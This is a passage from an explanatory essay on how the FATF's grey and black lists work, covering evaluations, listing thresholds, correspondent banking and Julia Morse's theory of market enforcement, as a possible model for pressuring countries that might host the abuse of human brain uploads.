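# FATF blacklisting as a model for pressuring countries that host the abuse of digital minds

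## The FATF and the abuse of digital minds: the background

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income) and against the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It reviews how well countries meet those standards and publishes lists of those that fall short. It cannot fine a government or send in police, but many governments work hard to get off its lists. People who study the lists disagree about why, and about how much changes after a country passes new laws to comply.

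FATF-style blacklisting might one day be used against countries that host the abuse of digital minds. Nobody has yet copied a human mind into a computer, but if it becomes possible, some people will want to run copies of others without permission, or to hurt the copies, and they will look for a country that lets them. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to blacklist such countries, so anyone arguing for or against the idea has to extrapolate from the lists' record in finance.

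### The FATF and its two lists

The G7 group of rich democracies founded the FATF at its 1989 summit in Paris, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*, and the FATF published 40 recommendations against money laundering a year later. Its remit later expanded to include terrorism and proliferation. The standards that the FATF (2012) adopted still have 40 recommendations, covering subjects from how banks identify their customers to extradition.

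The FATF counts 38 countries and territories as members, among them the United States, China, India and most of the large European economies. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council bring the total to 40. The other members suspended Russia in February 2023 and had not readmitted it by June 2026. Most of the world therefore has no seat, but it does not escape review. Nine regional sister bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, apply the same standards to their own members, as CFATF's *Global Network* explains. Delegates from this wider network, which the FATF (2026) puts at more than 200 jurisdictions, meet alongside the members in Paris. ("Jurisdiction" is the usual word because some places on the roll, such as Hong Kong, have their own financial laws without being states.)

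The FATF rests on a political commitment by its members, not on a treaty. Its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which ministers approved to govern its work, is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". In it, members promise to carry out the recommendations in full and to undergo mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries and international bodies review a country's laws and results. A member that broke this promise would answer to the other members rather than to a court. The members meet at least three times a year in an assembly called the plenary, which decides by consensus.

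The FATF keeps two public lists. The grey list covers countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to an action plan and are under increased monitoring. FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 countries in June, after Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined it. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left in October, which brings the number to 18, according to the summary in *International cooperation* (2026), a page by the Finnish financial regulator, FIN-FSA. The black list covers high-risk countries against which the FATF calls on others to act, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

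The FATF asks every state to apply countermeasures against North Korea, meaning restrictions on dealings with the country. The first is to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks. Following a payment shows why losing these relationships hurts, and why even countries far from being blacklisted worry about it.

### How a dollar payment leaves a small country

A correspondent bank holds accounts and makes payments for a foreign bank, and so gives it access to another country's currency and payment system. Suppose a builders' merchant in Tonga owes $20,000 to a timber supplier in Oregon. The merchant's bank is small and has no American branch, but it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. The payment then follows the scheme in CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) (the CPMI is a committee of central banks that works on payment systems):

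1. The Tongan bank takes the price, in Tongan currency, out of the merchant's account.
2. It sends the New York bank a payment instruction, usually over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks share.
3. The New York bank deducts $20,000 from the Tongan bank's dollar account.
4. It passes $20,000 to the supplier's bank, either by crediting an account which that bank holds with it or through an American payment system to which both belong.
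5. The supplier's bank credits the supplier.

Several banks make the payment by changing entries in their books, without sending cash across the Pacific. This works only while the New York bank is willing to keep the Tongan bank as a customer. If the New York bank closes the account, the Tongan bank has to find another correspondent or go through a third bank that still has one, which costs more and takes longer. If it can do neither, its customers cannot pay in dollars.

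The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) cites a 2022 International Monetary Fund report that two small Tongan banks lost their US dollar accounts. Across the South Pacific, the number of active correspondents fell by about 60 per cent between 2011 and 2022, against about 30 per cent worldwide, even though the number of payments rose in all seven island countries the Reserve Bank examined. The correspondents that the CPMI's working group interviewed mostly blamed withdrawals on the cost of complying with rules against money laundering and on uncertainty about how much checking would be enough to avoid a penalty. Correspondents earn little revenue from a small country to cover that cost.

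Sources disagree about how bad this is. The World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) describes some countries as on the edge of financial isolation, while the Reserve Bank of Australia found that the region's banks had so far kept enough links to go on making payments. The governments concerned are treating it as serious. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a $68 million scheme, with World Bank money, to hire a bank that would step in when a country loses its correspondent banks in a major currency.

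The Pacific figures give some idea of how exposed a small economy is to decisions made in a foreign bank's compliance department, and any theory of why the FATF's lists work has to account for that exposure. The figures do not measure the effect of the lists themselves, because banks were leaving for several reasons at once, including a general wish after the financial crisis to shed unprofitable business.

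### Digital minds, and how close they are

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be built from scratch or made by scanning and emulating a particular person's brain, in which case it is called an upload. An upload would start out with that person's memories and character, or something close to them. People disagree about whether it would also have experiences that matter morally, but we will assume for now that it would.

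Uploading requires a working brain emulation, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews progress towards one. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which summarises the report, defines an emulation as a computer model that aims to match a brain's biological parts and their internal cause and effect at a chosen level of detail. Building one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a digital model that combines the two. Researchers have made the most progress on mapping the wiring. Recording is less advanced, and when the report came out, nobody had recorded any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. Critics were still pointing out that the field had not produced a convincing digital worm.

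Most of the recent news is about the fruit fly. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a software copy of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections, moving a simulated body. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that it cannot form a memory, because the model has no rules for changing connections with experience. In September the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord that carries signals between brain and body. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the map to the public in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*.

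In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) flatly rejects some headlines' claim that this meant scientists had uploaded a fly. A wiring map records how many connections run from each neuron to each other neuron, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the individual cells. Modellers have to guess these. In the simplest model, which Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same settings. It adds up its inputs, leaks a little charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. A single number, found by trial and error, sets the strength of all the connections. Remarkably, this crude model produces some fly-like behaviour, but it is still far from a copy of a particular fly, and uploading a person would require a copy of that particular person.

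Size is another obstacle. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has about a million times as many as a fly's. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion to pay people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons. Checking the male fly's brain took 44 person-years. At that rate a human brain would take tens of millions, so nobody will map one until software does nearly all of the checking.

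Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a few decades as the likely wait for a human emulation. The wait could be shorter, because more than nine-tenths of the mouse estimate is for human checking that AI may soon take over. Cheaper checking would not supply the missing recordings, though. A few decades seems a reasonable working figure, but it is very uncertain in both directions.

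### Two abuses, and what copying does to them

The first abuse is running a copy of a person without that person's consent. The second is making a copy suffer. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. A company could run a stolen upload in pleasant surroundings, doing work it enjoys, but still without the person's consent. Or a person might agree to be scanned, and the copy might end up with somebody who torments it.

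Consent would be difficult even with honest operators. Researchers map a fly's nervous system by staining it with heavy metals, slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under an electron microscope. If human scanning worked the same way, it would destroy the brain, and the person whose consent was at issue would be dead. Relatives or a public prosecutor would have to complain on that person's behalf, though the copy might also object if it were allowed to communicate with the outside world.

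Countries could ban both abuses, and many probably would. The difficulty is havens, countries whose laws or inaction let people within them do what most other countries forbid. Havens are an old problem in finance, and the FATF's lists are largely a response to them. They would be a worse problem with uploads, because an upload is a file that can be sent abroad.

The fly map suggests how quickly people may find new uses for a brain file once it is published. Janelia and its partners spent ten years making the map. Two days after its publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had used it to steer a fly around the video game Minecraft, helped only by an AI model, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞*. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that others soon connected it to Doom and Super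 Mario 64, and Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) adds parallel parking and Bitcoin trading. Most of these were stunts, and Mineault found that in most of the demos whose code he could find, the fly's wiring did not carry the whole path from sensing to movement. Some onlookers were still uneasy, and one Reddit user compared the treatment of the virtual fly to torture. Mineault answers that virtual fly brains are not conscious, but that answer would not apply to a faithful human upload if uploads can feel at all.

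Researchers released the fly map on purpose. A thief who got hold of a human upload could share it just as fast, and nobody could recall it. Stolen money is in one account at a time, so a bank can deal with it by freezing the account. When police seize a server holding a stolen upload, they rescue, or at least stop, the copies on that server but not those elsewhere. After one successful theft, the number of victims depends on how many computers the people holding the file can get, and those computers can all be in one place. A hundred and ninety countries could enforce a ban perfectly and still save very few copies if one more country had enough servers and allowed the abuse.

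A hobbyist can run a simulation of a fly's brain at home, but a human upload would need far more computing power, at least at first. Its abusers would therefore need a host country with data centres and the electricity to run them.

### Hosta

Hosta is an imaginary country of that kind. A clinic abroad has scanned several hundred people, each of whom agreed to have their scan run once, for medical research. An employee sells the files to a company in Hosta. The company runs thousands of copies, sells their clerical work over the internet to foreign customers who pay in dollars, and punishes copies that refuse to work. The victims' home countries have outlawed all of this, but their police have no powers in Hosta.

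Why does Hosta not stop it? There are at least three possible answers, and they give three quite different countries.

In one version, Hosta is **unable** to police the company. Its government would like the servers gone, but it has no law that mentions uploads and no police officers who could tell a computer running a tormented mind from one running payroll software. The grey list already includes a country in a similar position. Haiti has been on it since June 2021 and has missed every deadline in its action plan, and the FATF acknowledges both the government's commitment and the social, economic and security problems it faces.

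In another version Hosta is **unwilling** to act, because the company pays licence fees, buys electricity and employs a minister's cousin. Hosta could close the company within a week but prefers the income. Many small states earn money from services that larger ones dislike. The Reserve Bank of Australia, for instance, listed Vanuatu's sale of citizenship and its offshore financial centre among the concerns that were putting pressure on the country's links to foreign banks. Selling passports is far less serious than sheltering torture, but in both cases the government weighs what the business brings in against what the country loses by being known for it.

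In the last version, Hosta is the **operator**. A ministry owns the servers, so there is no company to close. The copies work for the state, perhaps on weapons research or on breaking into foreign networks. North Korea is the obvious comparison, since the FATF's complaint against it includes the state's own illicit activities.

These countries could be hard to tell apart from abroad. A government that depends on the fees has good reason to claim that it lacks trained inspectors, and a ministry can conceal its role by using a private firm. Real cases also overlap. In October 2026 the FATF pressed Myanmar over the fraud and scam operations on its territory, and an outsider would struggle to say how much of that trade continues because officials cannot stop it and how much because some of them profit from it.

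The distinction matters because the effect of a public list on a government depends on what that government wants and is able to do. Suppose most of the world had agreed on a standard for the treatment of uploads, foreign experts had evaluated Hosta against it, and Hosta's name had gone on a list. Would that change what Hosta does if it is unable to stop the abuse, if it is unwilling to, or if it runs the servers itself?

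## How a country is evaluated, listed and removed

If other governments treated Hosta the way the FATF treats a country with weak financial controls, Hosta would first receive a questionnaire, and a public listing would follow years later, if at all. Monaco left the grey list on 30 October 2026, more than four years after the inspection that led to its listing. The FATF once used a quicker method, but it caused resentment, which partly explains why the present method is so careful.

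### From peer review to two lists

For about its first ten years the FATF relied on peer review. Members reported on their own laws and, from the early 1990s, sent experts to examine one another. A bad report embarrassed a member in front of the others. Peer review put no such pressure on countries outside the membership, which held much of the money that concerned the members.

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more in 2001. FATF members had written the criteria and were applying them mostly to non-members, many of which considered this illegitimate. The International Monetary Fund, whose help the FATF wanted with evaluations, was also uneasy about it. The FATF added no names after 2001, and in October 2006 it removed the last one, Myanmar.

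The present system began in 2007, according to the FATF's general page on listing, and the FATF strengthened it in 2009. In February 2010 it published two statements, which became the black list and the grey list. In the first, it called for action against Iran and a few other countries. In the second, it named 20 countries that had agreed to fix their weaknesses. These included Greece and Turkey, both FATF members, whose listing would have been hard to imagine under the earlier scheme. Countries were now listed mainly through evaluations that members also had to undergo, and they had a say in the plan for getting off.

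In 2013 the FATF adopted a method for rating countries on results as well as laws. Until then, a country could get good ratings by passing the right laws, even if it never used them.

### What the assessors rate

A mutual evaluation produces two sets of ratings. The first covers technical compliance, meaning whether a country has the laws and powers that the standards require. A bill still before parliament does not count. Assessors rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 recommendations. *FATF Recommendations in 5th Mutual Evaluations*, a guide from the compliance software company ComplyCube, explains these ratings as meaning no, minor, moderate and major shortcomings, respectively.

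The other set is for effectiveness, meaning whether those laws and powers produce the intended results. Assessors rate the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes". A moderate rating means the country needs major improvements, and a low rating means it needs fundamental ones.

The table below describes the outcomes in ordinary language. The last column gives ratings for an imaginary country with good laws, discussed below.

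| Outcome | What the assessors look for | Imaginary country |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk and policy | Officials know where the dangers are and work together on them | Substantial |
| 2. Foreign co-operation | The country helps foreign investigators and asks for their help | Substantial |
| 3. Financial firms | Banks and crypto firms check customers, and supervisors check the firms | Moderate |
| 4. Other exposed businesses | Lawyers, estate agents, casinos and the like do the same | Low |
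| 5. Companies and trusts | Police can quickly find out who really owns a company | Moderate |
| 6. Financial intelligence | Investigators use the reports that banks send in | Moderate |
| 7. Money laundering cases | Prosecutors bring cases and courts punish the guilty | Low |
| 8. Confiscation | The state takes criminals' money away | Moderate |
| 9. Terrorist financing cases | Prosecutors bring cases and courts punish the guilty | Moderate |
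| 10. Terrorists' assets | The state freezes them fast and protects charities from misuse | Moderate |
| 11. Weapons proliferation | The state freezes the assets of those under UN sanctions | Moderate |

Under the FATF's (2022) procedures for the current round of evaluations, the burden is on the country to prove that it complies and that its system works. A government that convicts many money launderers but keeps poor records of the convictions may therefore get a worse rating than it deserves.

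### From the questionnaire to the published report

Monaco is not a member of the FATF, so MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's committee on money laundering and one of the FATF's regional counterparts, assessed it in the fourth round of evaluations. MONEYVAL's minutes from 2022 record the visit. The fifth round began in 2024 under revised rules, but the sequence of steps is broadly the same. The procedures the FATF (2024) published that October give the timetable for its own members.

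A country whose report the plenary will discuss in October must first submit a written account of its laws by 1 July of the previous year. The assessors judge the country by the standards in force on that day, so that the rules do not change halfway through. They then visit the country to meet ministries, police and supervisors, and also private businesses, because banks and estate agents have to carry out most of the checks.

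After the visit, the assessors write a draft, the country comments on it, and the assessors write a second draft. Outside reviewers then have three weeks to examine the second draft. They cannot change the draft, but the assessors must answer their substantive comments, and the country sees everything the reviewers wrote. At least nine weeks before the plenary, the assessors and the country meet face to face to settle what they can. About three weeks later, the draft goes to all the members.

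A working group narrows the remaining disputes to about five, and the plenary discusses them for three or four hours. The plenary changes the text only by consensus, so a country that wants a better rating has to persuade nearly every delegation. The assessors' version is likely to survive if even a few delegations defend it.

Before the FATF publishes a report, members and regional bodies have two weeks to point out serious errors. Publication goes ahead unless at least two of them raise the same error. One aim of this check is to stop poor assessments from damaging "the FATF brand", since the FATF depends on outsiders trusting its reports.

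A government cannot avoid review by withholding a bad report, because the FATF can review a country solely for failing to allow publication in good time. It can also review a country solely for refusing to join either the FATF or a regional body.

### Which results send a country to review

After an evaluation, a country goes by default into regular follow-up and reports on its own progress after three years. Countries with more serious weaknesses go into enhanced follow-up, in which outside experts check their progress. One non-compliant rating or one outcome rated low is enough to put a country there. The worst performers go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that decides which countries to propose for the lists.

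In the fifth round, any one of these results sends a country to the review group:

- The assessors rate it partially compliant or non-compliant on 15 or more of the 40 recommendations.
- They give it one of those two ratings on three or more of six core recommendations. The six cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, checks on customers, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
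- They rate it low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low.
- They rate it low on six or more outcomes.

The FATF's general page still gives the fourth-round threshold for the first test, which is 20 poor ratings instead of 15. The other three tests are the same in both rounds. The FATF (2022) amended its procedures again in June 2026, so anyone who needs the exact numbers should check the latest text.

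The imaginary country in the table easily passes both legal tests, because its assessors find it compliant or largely compliant on 34 recommendations and partially compliant on six, none of them core. But it gets two low ratings and seven moderate ones for results, nine in total, so the plenary refers it. Its parliament has done nearly everything the FATF wanted, but prosecutors rarely bring a case and nobody supervises the estate agents.

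The cut-offs produce some odd results. If slightly better supervision of the estate agents had raised outcome 4 from low to moderate, the country would have had only one low rating and would not have been referred. A country with five low ratings, three moderate and three substantial would also avoid referral, because it is one low rating short of the last test and one low or moderate rating short of the test before it. Most people would say that this second country was in a worse state than the one the plenary referred.

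As a partial remedy, the FATF lets any member or regional delegation with "direct and specific knowledge" of a problem nominate a country for review, whatever its ratings. Grounds include a serious risk of money laundering, backsliding after an evaluation and a persistent failure to help foreign investigators. A nominated country gets time to explain itself, but not the one-year grace period that normally follows a bad evaluation. Nomination makes the system less dependent on ratings, but it also gives governments more room to pursue disputes with other countries.

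The FATF put Kuwait on the grey list in February 2026, mostly over results. By then, Kuwait had made significant progress on the vast majority of its evaluators' recommendations, according to the FATF (2026). Its action plan had only three items: get estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones to report suspicious customers, make its register of company owners accurate, and investigate more cases of people carrying illicit cash across the border.

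### Which countries get priority

A referral does not always lead to an active review. In October 2024 the FATF (2024) changed the rules on which countries to take first, in order to concentrate on those that could do the most damage to the international financial system. It gives priority to a country that meets any of three conditions:

- It is a member of the FATF.
- The World Bank classes it as a high-income country, unless its financial sector consists of two or fewer banks.
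- Its financial sector is larger than $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits). The fourth-round figure was $5 billion.

Monaco would qualify for active review on income alone. A middle-income country as small as Tonga would normally go into what the FATF calls the pool. Countries in the pool still have to correct their weaknesses, under the supervision of the body that evaluated them, but the review group does not pursue them. The group can move a country from the pool into active review at any time if delegations raise a concern.

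Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed get special treatment even if they have more than $10 billion. The FATF announced that it would give them priority only if it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Its procedures, however, appear to make priority the default. They send such a country to the pool if the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. If delegates disagree, the country would therefore be left alone under the announcement but stay in line for review under the procedures. A least developed country that comes under review normally has two years to improve, instead of the usual one, before the FATF decides whether to list it.

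The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the new round. Whether this makes the system fair is a separate question, and there is little evidence yet. The plenary adopted the first two fifth-round reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). A year of observation follows each report, so the countries now on the grey list were almost certainly listed under the old thresholds.

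A threshold based on money makes sense for money laundering, but it would be a poor guide to the abuse of uploads, since a country with a small banking sector could still host large data centres.

### Observation, listing and removal

A country under active review usually has 12 months to improve before the FATF decides whether to list it. During this observation period, the country works on the most important reforms with help from the body that evaluated it. If it completes all or nearly all of them, it leaves the process without being listed.

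If it does not, the review group draws up an action plan in consultation with the country, with a deadline for each item. The new rules call this plan a revised roadmap. The FATF then asks for a high-level political commitment, a promise by the country's political leaders, not just its officials, to carry out the plan. Once the plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF names the country publicly. The four countries that joined the grey list in 2026 did so 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports were adopted.

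If a country fails its observation period and refuses to commit to a plan, the FATF can issue the kind of statement it uses for the black list. Refusing is therefore a poor way to avoid the grey list, which carries a milder public warning.

Monaco made its commitment in June 2024. Its plan had six parts, and only some of the work could be done by passing laws. Monaco had to:

- understand better the risk that people were using it to hide the proceeds of tax fraud committed abroad;
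- ask other countries more often to find and seize criminals' assets;
- punish businesses more firmly for breaking the rules, including those on disclosing who owns a company;
- finish staffing its financial intelligence unit, the office that receives reports of suspicious transactions, and get better and faster reports from businesses;
- give its investigating judges and prosecutors more resources, and see that courts imposed adequate sentences;
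- seize more property that it suspected came from crime.

While a country is on the list, the review group rates each item as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. The country reports at every second plenary, or at every plenary if it has missed the deadlines for most of its items. After about a year, the group can conclude that overall progress is insufficient, which can lead to blacklisting.

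Myanmar made its commitment in 2020, its plan expired in 2021, and the FATF blacklisted it in 2022, according to the FATF text that Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) circulated. Cameroon has also missed all its deadlines but remains on the grey list, and the FATF notes that it continues to make progress. The rules allow the FATF to escalate but do not require it to. In October 2026 the FATF told Vietnam to make tangible improvements by the next plenary or face unspecified "next steps", according to *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finanssivalvonta, the Finnish financial regulator.

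When delegates cannot agree, a country's status stays the same. A group of friendly governments can therefore resist a country's blacklisting, and a group of hostile ones can resist its removal from the list. If Hosta had loyal customers among the members, this rule could help it stay off the blacklist.

FATF members face additional pressure. A member that has not made the necessary improvements after three years can expect a high-level FATF mission to meet its ministers. If that fails, the FATF issues a public statement, and the plenary may consider suspending or ending the country's membership.

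A country that has completed its plan on paper must also pass an on-site visit before it can leave the grey list. The review group sends a team of at least five people, normally for two days, to check whether the reforms are in place and likely to last, and whether the government still supports them. The team meets a minister, officials and private firms. The group considers the team's report at the next meeting, and if the findings are favourable, the country comes off the list.

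Monaco reached this stage in June 2026, when the FATF made an initial finding that the country had substantially completed its plan. Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, noted that the visit was still to come. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were at the same point. All four left the grey list on 30 October, after four years for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three for Bulgaria, a little over two for Monaco and two for Côte d'Ivoire.

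Two days is a short time to inspect a country's financial system, but members of the team have usually followed the country for years and know what to ask. The next full evaluation is a more serious test. According to the FATF's page on its assessment method, the FATF aims to evaluate each country every six years in the fifth round, compared with an average of about ten in earlier rounds. The plenary can ask for a new rating sooner if the country repeals an important law or a court strikes one down.

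### What the lists ask of other countries

The FATF cannot itself restrict a bank's business, so it relies on governments to act. Under Recommendation 19, which covers higher-risk countries, governments must make their banks carry out enhanced due diligence on dealings with a country when the FATF calls for it. Banks must then find out more about who a customer is, where the money came from and what a transaction is for, and watch the account more closely afterwards. Governments must also be able to impose countermeasures, both when the FATF calls for them and on their own initiative.

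Assessors rate every country on Recommendation 19, so a government without the necessary powers gets a lower rating at its next evaluation. This gives even a government with no particular interest in Iran or North Korea a reason to have the rules ready.

The lists involve three levels of response. After the plenary of 30 October 2026 they stood as follows:

| List | What the FATF asks of other countries | Countries |
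|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Take the FATF's findings into account when judging risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen |
| Black list, enhanced checks | Make banks apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Apply enhanced due diligence and restrict dealings | Iran, North Korea |

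The FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, and it says that its standards do not envisage de-risking, in which banks cut off whole classes of customers instead of judging each one. It also asks governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charity work or the money that migrants send home. It repeats this request for Myanmar, even though that country is on the black list.

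Countermeasures go much further. The FATF wants countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and subsidiaries on their territory, and limit business with North Koreans. Against Iran, its suggested measures include limits on Iranian banks opening branches abroad and on foreign banks opening branches in Iran. The FATF has said it will consider suspending the countermeasures if Iran ratifies two UN conventions, on organised crime and on terrorist financing, and puts them into effect in line with the FATF's standards. Iran has ratified both, but with reservations that the FATF considers far too broad. Even if the countermeasures were suspended, Iran would stay on the black list until it finished the action plan it has had since 2016.

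National law determines what a bank must do when a country is listed, and it can be stricter than the FATF. British law used to require enhanced checks on customers from both grey-listed and black-listed countries. Since 30 June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), only a black-listing triggers these checks automatically. The rule applies to people who live in a listed country and companies based there, but not to people who were only born there. British banks must still apply enhanced checks wherever they find a high risk, and where a customer lives is one of the factors in assessing that risk.

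The United States leaves more of the decision to banks. After the October plenary, the Treasury's financial crimes office told them to consider the FATF's position on each listed country when they review their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank's compliance officer in New York therefore decides how to treat a customer in Kenya or Vietnam.

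## The view that banks and investors enforce the lists

The FATF asks for no special checks on grey-listed countries, but Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks that compliance officers enforce the grey list anyway. In her theory of market enforcement, banks and investors put pressure on a listed country by acting in their own interests, and no government has to impose sanctions. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) tested the theory on the spread of laws against funding terrorists. Morse also wrote a book about the theory, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

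### From a list in Paris to a vote in parliament

The process starts when banks accept the FATF's judgement about which countries are risky. Banks have to assess this risk, but even specialists disagree about whether it depends on weak laws or on the amount of dirty money passing through. In a talk about her book at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse pointed out that the United States has strong laws, but its financial system is so large that even a small criminal share would be a lot of money. Banks can use the FATF's list as an answer because it comes out on known dates and follows from ratings with published thresholds, and they can add it to a scoring model as a variable.

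The list would be less believable if it looked like a tool of American foreign policy. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a former US Treasury official's review of Morse's book, reports that Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies that have appeared on the list.

Banks have little reason of their own to care where money comes from, because a criminal's deposit is worth as much to them as anyone else's. Governments therefore made them responsible for checking. The United States began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the FATF later spread "know your customer" rules to the rest of the world. Under these rules, banks must look harder at riskier customers, but have to work out for themselves who those are. Regulators punish banks that get it wrong. Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches, and in 2021 regulators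 fined banks nearly $2 billion for weak controls.

A listing can make a profitable account unprofitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a New York bank earns $100,000 a year from a small foreign bank's account and spends $60,000 checking the payments. It also estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $1 billion fine, an expected cost of $10,000. The account makes $30,000 a year. Then the FATF lists the foreign bank's country. The checks now cost $90,000, and the bank doubles its estimate of the chance of a fine, which raises the expected cost to $20,000. The account now loses $10,000 a year, so the New York bank may raise its fees or close the account without anyone ordering it to. It would keep an account that brought in $10 million a year, because that account would still be profitable with the same added costs.

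Software speeds up the response. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes automated systems that hold a risk grade for each country, which banks typically update when the FATF publishes its decisions. A payment that would have gone straight through the day before may have to wait for an employee to review it.

Investors can react too, even if no regulator would fine them. They may use the list as a shortcut for judging a country, and a middle-income country that is added to it appears alongside Yemen and Syria. When Panama returned to the list, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that some foreign institutions might cut back their dealings with Panamanian banks.

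Local banks now pay more to send and receive money, wait longer for it, and may lose a correspondent. This also affects their customers, including importers and families with relatives abroad. The banks respond by lobbying their own government for stricter regulation, which is unusual for banks. Complaining to the FATF would not help, because it never told anyone to stop dealing with them, and they cannot argue with every compliance department in New York and London. Morse found that banking associations were often the ones who alerted the government, because senior politicians had sometimes never heard of the FATF.

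In the last step the government passes the laws, and the FATF takes the country off the list.

The arrangement suits the FATF's members, who can put pressure on an ally without the political damage of imposing sanctions on it. But Morse admits that nobody can order the banks to come back once the country has reformed.

### When market enforcement should work

Morse's account applies only if banks and investors regard the organisation that draws up the list as a credible judge of countries' policies, and if those countries are competing for money that could go elsewhere.

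A large economy is not enough to meet the first condition. Although the EU is one of the world's largest markets, Zerden describes the European Commission's 2019 attempt to publish its own list as a failure. The second condition helps explain why the black list has had so little effect on North Korea, which has few foreign banking links left to lose.

The theory also assumes that regulators already punish banks for handling illicit money. The FATF's list shows banks where they are most at risk of punishment, but regulators impose it. A list of countries that shelter the abuse of uploads would at first lack this backing, because no regulator fines banks for handling the earnings of copied minds. Governments would have to make that an offence before banks had a selfish reason to consult the list. If they did, Hosta's company would be vulnerable, since its foreign customers pay in dollars. Hosta's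 government would feel the pressure only if the rest of the economy also needed foreign banks.

### How quickly listed countries changed their laws

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had a law against financing terrorism. The attacks of 11 September that year created plenty of political will and led to a number of laws, but many of them were full of gaps. By 2009 only about 20 countries had what Morse counts as a strong law, and by 2015 more than 100 did. The FATF published the first of its present lists in February 2010, just before the rise.

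Timing alone proves little, so Morse compared the countries that the FATF listed with those it did not. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that stayed off the list had a strong law, and none of those that were later listed did. The listed countries then overtook the others. Morse estimates that after 60 months a listed country had an almost 100 per cent chance of having a strong law, compared with about 25 per cent for an unlisted country.

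She also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. She probably means that they acted at eight times the rate, since 100 per cent is only four times 25 per cent. A country with a 25 per cent chance of acting within five years has a 75 per cent chance of not acting. At eight times the rate, the chance of not acting falls to 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10 per cent. The chance of acting is then about 90 per cent, which is close to her figure of 100 per cent.

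This is strong evidence that listing changes laws. The listed countries overtook Germany and Brazil, even though the FATF lists countries with serious weaknesses, which one would expect to be slower than the rest. The evidence that banks cause the change is weaker, because a listed country also has an action plan with deadlines, and foreign officials keep asking about its progress. Either could also lead a parliament to act faster.

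Morse's best answer is that the countries for which cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. Market enforcement would predict this pattern, but it is less clear that a theory based on action plans and repeated reminders would. Still, countries with many foreign banking links may also have more officials who know how to draft financial crime laws, so the pattern does not prove that markets enforce the lists.

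### Bankers as lobbyists

Thailand and the Philippines are the main case studies in Morse's book, and in both of them businesses pressed the government to act.

The FATF put Thailand on the grey list in February 2010. Two years later Thailand still lacked the laws it had promised, and the FATF moved it to a harsher category that the Thai press called the "Dark Grey List". A few months later, Twatchai Yongkittikul, the secretary general of the Thai Bankers Association, told a news conference that some foreign institutions were avoiding transactions with Thai ones, and others wanted more information about payments from Thai banks (The Nation, *Govt pushed for laws on money laundering*, 2012). He said foreign customers of Thai exporters were wondering whether to transfer money to Thailand, and warned that Thais might become unable to use their credit cards abroad if the country was still on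 the list after February 2013.

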